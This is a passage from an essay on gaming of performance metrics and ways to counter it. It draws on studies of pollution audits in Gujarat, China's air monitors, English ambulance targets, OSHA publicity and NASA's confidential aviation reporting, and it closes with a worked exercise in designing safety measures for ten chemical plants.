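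The same reasoning applies to an inspector who has time to check only two of a plant's ten safety procedures. Suppose the plant pays a fine of 1,000 for each failure the inspector finds. If the inspector chooses the two at random, skipping a procedure costs 200 on average. A manager who would have to spend 300 to follow each procedure will follow none of them. If the inspector names two procedures in advance, the manager will follow those two. But if following a procedure costs only 150, the manager will follow all ten when the checks are random and only two when they are announced. The inspector should therefore announce which procedures will be checked if following one costs more than the average fine for skipping it, and otherwise choose them at random without telling the manager.

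Lazear applies this to school tests. Pupils who find learning hard may do no work at all if the test could cover anything, so the school should tell them exactly what it will require. Quick learners will study more widely if they can't predict the questions. On this view, the predictable tests that Jennings and Bearak studied may have helped some of the weakest pupils, who could have learned even less if the tests had been unpredictable.

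An announced check can motivate people, but its result is weak evidence about anything it didn't cover. If the manager follows the two procedures the inspector named, head office still knows nothing about the other eight. A random check of two procedures gives an unbiased, though rough, estimate of compliance with all ten. The pollution calendar had the same weakness. It led to somewhat cleaner air on the announced days, which made the readings a biased measure of air quality on the other days.

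Occasional crackdowns are a compromise between announced and random checks. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. A company whose managers would ignore thinly spread inspections could choose a fifth of its plants at random each quarter, tell them they will be inspected, and check all ten procedures there. In any one quarter, this would achieve no more than naming two procedures at every plant, but over time every procedure at every plant would get some attention. Some of the gains might also last if a plant buys equipment or trains people to pass its checks.

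### Choosing the weights afterwards

A company that sets its metric's weights after the year ends can adjust them for any gaming it has noticed, which it can't do if it chooses them at random. Manheim recommends leaving only part of the metric undecided until then, such as the weights or the option to discard a measure, because a metric designed entirely afterwards tends to justify a decision already made.

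Suppose the company warns its plants that it will discard any injury count that its own enquiries contradict. Suppressing injury reports would earn a plant manager a bonus of 10,000, but would take effort worth 3,000. If there is more than a 70% chance that the company will discard the count, the manager is better off not suppressing reports. The warning deters falsification, which secret weights do little to prevent, but only if the company can detect gaming afterwards.

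The policy can be unfair to honest managers. If the company discards the injury count everywhere because three plants cheated, a manager who spent the year fitting machine guards gets no credit for that work. It would be fairer to discard the count only at the plants where the enquiries contradicted it, but the company would need evidence about each plant. Managers also have to wait until January to learn what counted the previous March.

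Manheim suggests publishing the procedure for the choice and giving the decision to someone who is not directly involved. He also suggests committing in advance to a lottery at the end of the year. The lottery removes the opportunity for favouritism but also prevents the company from responding to what it has learned.

### The costs of change

Rotation makes it harder to follow a trend. If the plant scored 85 last year in an audit of housekeeping and 70 this year in an audit of vessel inspections, the directors can't tell whether it has become less safe. Changing only part of the audit reduces this problem. If the company replaces 20 of 60 questions each year, it can still compare scores on the other 40 with the year before. A plant that scores 90% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones has probably been preparing for the old ones, unless the new ones are harder. The company can check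 whether they are harder by first trying them at sites where the results have no consequences.

Staff and auditors must also learn each new definition, and at first they will make mistakes that can look like gaming or hide it. If the company changes its definition of an injury every two years, much of its data will come from people who are still learning the current one.

An organisation can avoid needless changes by replacing a metric only after someone has worked out how to exploit it. A reader commenting on the essay *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* proposes keeping the metric secret, offering a prize to the first employee who guesses it, and switching to another metric as soon as someone claims the prize. The prize would have to be large, because an employee who could use the secret to earn an extra 2,000 a year has little reason to reveal it for 500.

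Random checks treat people unequally even when everyone faces the same odds. If each plant has a 5% chance of an audit each year, about 60% of plants will go ten years without one, while about 9% will have two or more. Manheim notes that people may see randomisation as unfair and that it can weaken their motivation by loosening the link between what they do and what they earn. If a company promised every plant exactly one surprise visit a year, a plant visited in January could relax until December, so it is safer to leave some chance of a second visit. Corroding pressure vessels still need inspections on a fixed schedule, so random visits have to be added to those.

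Rotation is also of little use if all the available metrics are bad. In a well-known story, possibly just a joke, Soviet planners set a target for the number of nails, and factories made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to a target for weight, the factories made a few giant nails. Alternating between the targets would have produced useless nails of both sizes. A company would have a similar problem if it judged its ethics by training completions one year, written policies the next and hotline calls the year after.

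## Do independent checks make reported figures more honest?

A surprise inspection is of little use if the inspector wants the plant to pass. In most auditing markets, the organisation being audited chooses and pays the auditor, as factories often do for their safety certificates. An auditor who reports a problem may lose that client, and one known for strictness may struggle to find others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

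Since 1996 a court order has required the more polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

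The plants hired their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

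Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
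- They sent staff from engineering colleges, without warning, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the quarter in between 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. The results differed sharply for particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants within the limit, and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit and 19% fell in that band. Real readings can cluster just below a limit if plants clean up exactly as much as they have to. But this cluster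 mostly disappeared when the colleges took the readings, so the auditors had invented much of it.

Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of smoke readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

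In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both the old system, in which the plant was the customer, and the new one. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. This helps to show that the improvement did not come from hiring better people, since the same firms evidently reported less honestly when the plant was the customer.

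### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits. The difference was almost entirely in waste water and came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

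The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this, since even an honest audit gave plants slightly over a limit little reason to change. When inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when a plant was over ten times the limit.

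The new audits cost about $1,300 more per plant once the plants' spending on cleaner equipment is included. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300 per plant, but they call that estimate tentative.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

Every plant in the reformed group got all four parts of the reform, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. If they had only repeated the readings, a reputation for leniency would still have won an auditor more clients. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

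Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus started, a year after the other changes. There was no such jump at the other plants. The bonus is the most likely cause, though the researchers also reassigned auditors that year.

A laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separates the effect of a firm choosing its auditor from the effect of paying them, which usually go together in real audits. Participants playing auditors saw incomplete evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then reported which it was. According to the online appendix by Pensamiento and Valdés, auditors gave a favourable report 74% of the time in the version where the firm chose and paid them, 60% where it only paid them and 64% where it did neither.

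Being chosen therefore seems to affect auditors' leniency more than being paid. The chosen auditors were no more likely to believe that the firm was good, and they seem to have been returning a favour. Firms that could choose also preferred lenient auditors. Auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time were the first pick in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter ones. A second study found smaller differences, which were clear only when the evidence pointed strongly to a bad firm. Most players were about 20 and had no careers at risk, so professional auditors might respond more strongly to payment. Suppliers that pay for factory audits have often chosen the auditor too, which may explain the leniency that Short and colleagues found.

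Italy has tested random assignment on a larger scale. Until 2011, mayors appointed the auditors of their own towns' accounts. The government then began assigning auditors by lot. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Silvia Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched at different times. After the switch, towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. More honest bookkeeping alone is unlikely to explain the larger surpluses, since it should have made flattering accounts look worse. The effects were largest where mayors had been most likely to have a compliant auditor, and they were also larger where auditors had more expertise. A lottery may therefore lose some of the benefit when it assigns a novice to a town with complicated finances.

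Having someone other than the audited organisation choose the auditor helps only if that person wants accurate figures. For example, a chemical company's head office could assign auditors to its plants at random and pay them centrally, so that plant managers would lose their influence over the auditors. But if the directors also want favourable figures, they may prefer a lenient audit firm.

### Automatic air monitors in China

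Another approach is to automate the measurement. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and their leaders' careers depended partly on the results. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government introduced automatic stations that recorded pollution in real time.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the figures from 654 stations just before and just after the change. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed up. There was no reason for the air to get dirtier on the day a city switched systems, and a national event can't explain the jump because cities switched on different days.

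*Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimated that reported pollution rose after the switch to automated monitoring in more than 70% of 123 cities, with statistically significant rises in 33. This suggests that under-reporting was widespread. The lack of a rise in some cities makes it less likely that the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the earlier figures had probably led some of them to go without protection they would have wanted.

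When officials could no longer easily alter air pollution readings, some interfered with the air reaching the instruments. In March 2016 staff in a district of Xi'an secretly entered monitoring stations and stuffed cotton gauze into the samplers to filter out particles. The district's environmental director told the court of "immense pressure" from performance reviews tied to the readings, according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). The national ministry directly controlled the stations, as Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) notes, but local staff could still get inside. In Linfen, another city, people tampered with six automatic stations more than 100 times in a year, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018).

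Some officials interfered without touching the equipment. In the city of Shizuishan, they aimed a mist cannon, which sprays fine water droplets, at the air around a station on the roof of the environmental protection bureau. China Daily's *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* reports that the water ran down the building and froze, and that pictures of the ice spread online.

Other cities did reduce air pollution, but only near the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used satellite data to compare areas with and without a monitor. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in unmonitored areas, while cities as a whole had no significant improvement. The researchers also found 121 official documents, from 72 cities, that set out special measures near monitors,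 such as traffic restrictions and limits on burning coal. The gap was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation, so some officials had apparently switched from manipulating data to reducing pollution only near monitors.

### A second measure that nobody is paid to improve

Satellites can reveal this because Chinese officials were judged on readings from the ground stations and had no reason to care what a satellite recorded. Any organisation can use a second, low-stakes measure in the same way. Suppose the chemical company pays an outside firm to survey workers anonymously about injuries, and promises that the answers will not affect anyone's bonus. The survey includes small burns and bruises that don't belong in the official log, so it will show more injuries than the log even when everyone is honest.

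| | Injuries in the log | Injuries in the survey | Log as a share of survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| After the bonus, if the plant is safer | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| After the bonus, if fewer injuries reach the log | 12 | 30 | 40% |

The original gap of ten injuries does not show that anyone misreported, because the two measures count different things. The directors should look at whether the gap changes when the stakes change. If both figures fall together, the plant has probably become safer. If only the logged figure falls, the directors should find out why before they pay the bonus. Comparing several plants or years would reduce the effect of chance.

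A widening gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. The company may have changed the injury form, or injured workers may have become more willing to answer the survey. The improvement may be real but narrow, as it was near the Chinese monitors. A city that closes the factories beside its stations will report accurate readings that no longer represent the rest of the city. To tell narrow improvement from false readings, an investigator can put a second instrument next to the first. If the two agree, the readings are accurate and the gap comes from the monitor's location.

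The second measure works only while people have no reason or no means to distort it. If head office paid bonuses for good survey results, supervisors would soon coach workers on their answers. Satellite readings are safer because a city can't block the sensor with gauze, as it can with a ground monitor, and the main way to improve them is to clean the air over a wide area. Yang and colleagues want evaluators to use satellite data alongside ground readings when they judge cities.

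### Checkers with something to sell

In 2016 China's central government transferred the operation of its monitoring stations from city governments to six private firms. The design resembled parts of the Gujarat reform, because the cities neither chose their operator nor paid for its work at the stations. The operators could still sell the cities other things, such as monitoring equipment for industrial zones.

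Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2025) that cities took advantage of this. Among cities and firms that did any business together, the chance that a city gave its own operator a contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points after the reform, relative to the other five firms. The average chance in 2015 was 12.5%. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

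After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure, but satellite readings of the same areas did not change significantly. Ground stations nationwide also reported steadily cleaner air from 2016 to 2018, while the satellite figures stayed flat after an initial drop.

Nobody caught an operator altering a reading, so the collusion is an inference. Satellite estimates are also much less precise than ground readings and could miss a small real improvement. But after the contracts, cities took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. If cities had been cleaning the air near their stations, they should have taken more action against the factories there.

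The finding fits research on private auditors. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a Harvard Business School summary of many studies, lists the chance to sell other services and a long relationship with the client among the things that make monitors more lenient. American law restricts which other services accountants can sell to the companies they audit. China's government could have barred the operators from such contracts, although Fisman and colleagues suspect that fewer firms would then have bid to run the stations.

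Gujarat's engineering colleges had no such business to protect, because they never audited that class of plant themselves. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might start to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran longer than two years.

### Shallow checks and limited access

Independent auditors may have no reason to look very hard for problems. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) compared a global clothing brand's own auditors with independent outside ones and found that the brand's own auditors did better. The brand could supervise its staff more closely, and it wanted to know about problems that might embarrass it. The result concerns a buyer checking its suppliers, so it doesn't suggest that a factory should audit itself.

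Checking documents is usually quicker than checking conditions, but an auditor who reads forged inspection records thoroughly may find nothing wrong. Auditors can also examine the wrong things. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, by the campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights, argues that several firms auditing garment factories during the pandemic used methods that overlooked well-known warning signs of unpaid wages. The Gujarat experiment avoided much of this difficulty because a second person could repeat the measurement at the same chimney. An audit of whether staff feel free to complain is harder to repeat, because the second auditor has to persuade the same frightened people to talk.

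Checkers, including outside reviewers of AI companies, also depend on the organisation for access. An organisation can limit a check without refusing it outright. In an experiment described by the University of Florida (2025), managers who were deliberately misreporting financial information were more likely to be uncooperative with their auditors. They correctly expected that this would discourage scrutiny, even though it looked suspicious. Young auditors noticed the behaviour but were anxious about following up.

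The plants in Gujarat knew the auditors' dates in advance under both systems, so they could run their pollution controls for the day. They could also avoid the audit, and between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to submit nothing, so even honest auditors would have given the regulator too favourable a picture of the region.

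## Is it better to use several measures, lower the stakes or stop measuring?

Independent checks cost money, and the people who do them need oversight too. An organisation can also try to give people less reason to game a metric by judging them on several measures, lowering the stakes or not measuring at all. British ambulance services provide good evidence on stakes, because four governments set the same target but attached very different consequences to it.

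### One target in four countries

The target was for ambulances to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. England and Wales aimed to meet it by 2001, Northern Ireland by 2005 and Scotland by 2007–08. Only England tied the target to a public ranking. From 2002 to 2005, each English ambulance trust, the local body that ran the service, received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of the most urgent calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. When the government first rated hospitals this way, in 2001, twelve got no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

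*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that English trusts improved most on the standard that counted most towards their star ratings.

| Standard | Role in the star rating | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | 2002–03 (of 31) | 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 17 | 26 |
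| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 13 | 7 (April to September) |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wales never met its target of reaching 75% of the most urgent ambulance calls in time. Its government lowered the target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, but the service missed those too. Scotland was reaching fewer than 60% of these calls in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. A lack of money doesn't seem to explain the Welsh results, since Wales spent more per person on ambulances than rural English services did. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland later matched England's performance after making its health service more accountable for meeting targets.

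England's managers faced both public embarrassment and dismissal, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Bevan and Hamblin suspect it was embarrassment, partly because of an experiment in Wisconsin. Researchers published a ranking of some hospitals, gave others their results privately and gave a third group no results. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve. Patients did not switch hospitals afterwards, and managers had not expected them to, so fear of losing business was probably not the reason.

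### Altered times and reclassified calls

Some of England's improvement was false. The health inspectorate looked for times bunched just under eight minutes and found that staff at around a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand. One trust had a spike at every whole minute only because staff had rounded their entries. The inspectorate estimated that the worst alterations had improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

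That estimate leaves out reclassified calls, which Bevan and Hamblin find more troubling. Each trust decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms gave a call top priority only if an ambulance could arrive within the target time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once. But in 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had misrecorded response times, and that in some cases staff had changed a call's category after the job to fit the time achieved. A trust that reclassifies calls this way can meet the target by excluding its slowest responses, even if it records every time accurately.

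Exposure did not stop staff from altering call times. The inspectorate had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. By then, up to three years had passed and the service's leadership had changed at least twice.

Bevan and Hamblin still prefer England's approach to the Welsh one. They argue that people are unlikely to take a system seriously if it gives them no reason to game it, and that a system people don't take seriously won't improve anything. A government that wants a target to have an effect should therefore expect gaming and build in defences from the start. England did not do this, although witnesses had told a parliamentary committee in 2002 about the problems with definitions.

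### Publicity about violations that inspectors recorded

High stakes may cause less gaming if the people under pressure don't keep the records. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release when a workplace inspection led to large fines. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, but did not make the cutoff public.

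*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compares what happened near firms fined just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for issuing a press release. A fine just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because OSHA's offices did not always follow the rule. Later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres found an average of 0.45 fewer violations near firms fined just above the cutoff. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 near firms fined just below the cutoff. The published version (Johnson, 2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

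Gaming is an unlikely explanation, because inspectors recorded the violations and fines did not bunch below the cutoff. Inspections prompted by a death, or by an accident that put at least three workers in hospital, were also less common near firms fined just above the cutoff, by 47%. That figure is almost certainly too high. A fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, so if press releases caused the whole difference, each one would have prevented more accidents than there were to prevent. The direction is still reassuring, since employers can't easily hide accidents this serious.

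The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains that publicity improved compliance only in areas where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to make demands. Customers can add pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's violations. Now that Johnson has published the cutoff, employers have a reason to argue their fines down to just below it.

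### How low do the stakes have to be?

New Zealand enforced its six-hour limit for emergency departments through publication and informal pressure, without formal payment by results. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2021) concludes that even these incentives, weaker than England's, were enough to cause the gaming that Tenbensel and colleagues found.

Stakes can also be too low to achieve anything. From 1984 Scotland published comparisons of how patients fared at different hospitals, but deliberately did not present them as a league table. Two evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used the comparisons, partly because they distrusted the data. Since 1989, by contrast, New York State has publicly identified hospitals with unusually high death rates after heart bypass surgery. By 1992 the state had the lowest death rate for the surgery in the country, after adjusting for how ill the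 patients were, and hospitals named as poor performers did most to improve. But other researchers found that such reporting gives hospitals a reason to turn away the patients who are hardest to treat.

Lowering the stakes seems to reduce both gaming and real effort, as in the worked example where doubling the reward doubled both. It may also work less well once people have learned to game. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, distinguish "honest triers", who share the government's goals and don't manipulate their figures, from "reactive gamers", who share the goals but will game a target if they have a reason and a chance. They worry that honest triers will see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and become gamers. Halving the bonus would give those people no obvious reason to change back.

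Hamblin and Shuker would rather change who chooses the measures. They propose that the government set broad aims, that hospitals and local people agree how to measure progress, and that the results remain public. People may well be less inclined to game a measure they helped to choose. Similar agreements between the British government and local authorities were associated with better results, but that doesn't show that gaming fell. Hospitals could also choose measures that are easy to meet, as company boards may have done with executives' ESG targets.

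### Measures that pull against each other

Manheim compares 13 ways to improve a metric by how they affect its cost, simplicity, fairness, speed of feedback, resistance to corruption and the availability of data. All of them have some drawback or mixed effect. These are the main trade-offs for the options that don't depend on secrecy or chance:

| Option | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
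| Several separate measures | People neglect less of the goal | Staff may not know what to focus on, and each measure needs its own defences |
| One combined score | Easier to compare and reward | Hides differences between groups |
| A minimum standard | Less pressure to push the figure ever higher | People may stop improving once they reach it |
| Human judgement | Notices bad work that the numbers miss | Takes time and can seem unfair |
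| Figures used only for diagnosis | Early warning of trouble | Managers may start using them to judge people |
| No measurement | No cost and no distorted incentives | Nobody may manage what nobody measures |

Several measures work best when the obvious way to game one would worsen another. English ambulance trusts could improve their eight-minute results by keeping ambulances in towns, and some people alleged that they did so at rural patients' expense. But trusts also had to reach 95% of the most urgent calls within 14 minutes, or 19 in rural areas, which limited how long they could leave those patients waiting.

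Separate targets for separate organisations can lead one to protect its own figures at another's expense. Some English hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. This tied up ambulances that other people might need. A measure of the total time from the emergency call to treatment would have included that wait.

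Bevan and Hamblin also wanted to measure whether ambulances carried defibrillators and how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times improved but crews restarted no more hearts, somebody should ask how the trust got its faster times. Wales has since adopted a similar measure. In 2025 it dropped its eight-minute target, which it had not met even at the required 65% level since July 2020, according to Haines (2025), in *Ambulance response target to be scrapped*. The main measure for cardiac arrests is now the percentage of people whose heartbeat returns and lasts until they reach hospital, as NHS Wales' *Ambulance performance framework FAQ* explains. This is much closer to the goal of saving lives, although a service could still improve the percentage by leaving hopeless cases out of the count.

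Extra measures add little if people can game them all in the same way. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects when its pupils are cheating. At the chemical plant, a supervisor who keeps an injury out of the log also keeps it out of the count of working days lost, so adding that count wouldn't reveal the omission.

Combining measures or groups into one score can also mislead people when nobody is gaming. Suppose two plants have 500 workers each:

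| | Maintenance workers injured | Other workers injured | All workers injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 6 of 100 (6%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |
| Plant B | 20 of 400 (5%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 21 of 500 (4.2%) |

Plant B is safer for both groups, but its overall injury rate is 50% higher because it employs more people in the dangerous job. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A manager at Plant B could lower the overall rate by hiring more office staff.

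### Minimum standards

A minimum standard rewards people for reaching a fixed level but not for exceeding it. Manheim suggests that salespeople with a fixed target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or alienate customers than those who gain from every extra sale. Minimum standards also suit jobs where doing more brings little benefit. For example, little is gained by inspecting a sound pressure vessel twice as often as engineers recommend.

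Manheim also reports Steven Shorrock's objection that a limit on something related to efficiency will become a target. Shorrock's example is the legal limit on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may have ended up working more than before.

The chemical company could have the same problem if it allowed 30 days for safety repairs. Suppose half of its repairs had been taking 10 days and the other half 60. If every repair now takes 30 days, the average falls only from 35 days to 30, and the repairs that used to be quick take three times as long. The rule might still be worthwhile if the slow repairs were for the dangerous faults.

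Organisations can also meet a standard in ways that make the service worse. When England set a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, patients in many places could no longer book further ahead. Bevan and Hood add that a common standard lets the best performers slip back towards it. Basing each plant's standard on its own past results would prevent this but create the ratchet effect that Fisman and Wang looked for in China. The economist Alec Nove wrote of Soviet factories in 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

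Wales's new standards give staff less to gain from altering times near a cutoff. For serious emergencies other than cardiac arrests, NHS Wales' *Stakeholder briefing* (2025) describes a median response time of six to eight minutes, with a backstop of 90% of calls within 20 minutes. Under the old eight-minute target, changing a time from 8:10 to 7:59 turned a failure into a success. The same change would not affect a median of seven minutes. Staff could still be tempted to alter times just over 20 minutes.

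### Human judgement and early warnings

As an example of human judgement, Manheim describes programmers rating each other, who are unlikely to give a good rating to someone who writes code quickly but carelessly. People can game this too, by flattering the raters or trying to look busy, and colleagues competing for the same bonus may mark each other down. Judgement is no safeguard when the people judging want a favourable result, which may be why boards that use their discretion have tended to raise executives' ESG bonuses.

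Judgement is more useful when people use a figure to decide where to look. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which measure performance well enough to act on directly, and "tin openers", which only prompt an inquiry. They think most indicators are tin openers. An essay on Goodhart's law, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, similarly recommends that managers use several overlapping measures, retire them regularly, and respond to the results with an investigation instead of a reward or punishment.

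The essay also argues that reliance on proxies is a sign that managers don't trust their staff, and that they should instead agree on the results and resources and leave the rest to the people doing the work. That is good advice for a team whose results are visible, but it is harder to follow at a chemical plant, where even a careless team may go years without an explosion.

A measure meant for diagnosis can end up being used to judge people. British schools gave six-year-olds a reading test designed to find children who needed help, and officials were soon using it to judge teachers and schools. Managers may also hide whatever would trigger an investigation if investigations are unpleasant enough. The chemical company could reduce this problem by investigating unusually good results as well as bad ones. If a plant averages 20 injuries a year, luck alone will put the count below 12 or above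 29 in only about 4% of years. A company with ten such plants that investigated every count outside that range would have one false alarm every two or three years.

### Confidential reports from pilots

Investigators also need details that injury counts leave out, and the person who made the mistake may be the only one who knows them. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 two months later. United shared the information only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided people would report more if another organisation received the reports, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

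NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original reports. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not use a report to take action against anyone, except over crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it still will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and been the person's first known violation in five years. The FAA can still record the violation, so "no-blame reporting" is a slight exaggeration, but a pilot who makes an honest mistake has a good reason to report it.

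NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, now gives a figure of over 10,000. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but by the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organizations that could act on them. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge the painted cross on a closed area of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active one.

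The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Pilots also choose what to report, and may be most likely to report mistakes they want protection for. The system is good at revealing hazards, but it can't replace a metric that tracks whether those hazards are becoming more common.

A single employer would find it hard to copy NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. The FAA says nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it, and reports come from all over the country. At a plant with six people on a shift, a supervisor could probably guess who had reported a jammed valve. A group of companies could pool their reports through an outside body, which would also let them learn from each other's mistakes.

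### Designing measures for ten plants

Manheim sets out a process for designing a metric in six steps.

1. Work out how the system operates, who will use the metric and whom it will affect.
2. Agree on the goals, including long-term ones.
3. Decide which qualities matter most, such as low cost, fairness or quick feedback.
4. List possible measures and what each one misses.
5. Plan how to use the measures, and look for ways in which they could fail.
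6. Set a date for reviewing them, and decide what would justify an earlier review.

The best protection against gaming is for a metric's designers to imagine, before they adopt it, how people could game it. Manheim calls this exercise "pre-gaming". It resembles a pre-mortem, where a team imagines that its project has failed and tries to explain why. Manheim warns that people often run these exercises badly. This is probably partly because designers don't want to find fault with their own metric, so it makes sense to ask the people being measured how they could game it.

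Suppose the chemical company owns ten plants and wants new ways to measure safety. It invites several plant managers, shift supervisors and auditors to spend an afternoon working out how to get a perfect score by the end of the year without making anything safer.

| Proposed measure | How to game it | Change before adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Discourage reports, or give dangerous jobs to contractors | Include contractors, pay no bonus, and investigate unusually high and low counts |
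| Vessel inspections done on time | Sign for inspections nobody made, or postpone the due date | Have outside engineers repeat a random sample and approve any new dates |
| Average time to finish a repair | Close the job early and open a new one | Treat the same fault within 90 days as one long repair |
| Near-miss reports | File trivial reports to reach a quota | Set no quota, and let an outside body remove the names |
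| Ratings by engineers from other plants | Trade good ratings | Choose the visitors by lot, and never let two plants rate each other |

After this exercise, the company might pay a bonus only for vessel inspections, because outside engineers check them. It should make these inspections a minimum standard and keep the bonus small, so that managers don't neglect everything else. It could also follow OSHA's example and tell all ten plants whenever the engineers find a serious violation, and where. Workers' representatives should get the same information, since publicity worked for OSHA only where workers had some power to act on it.

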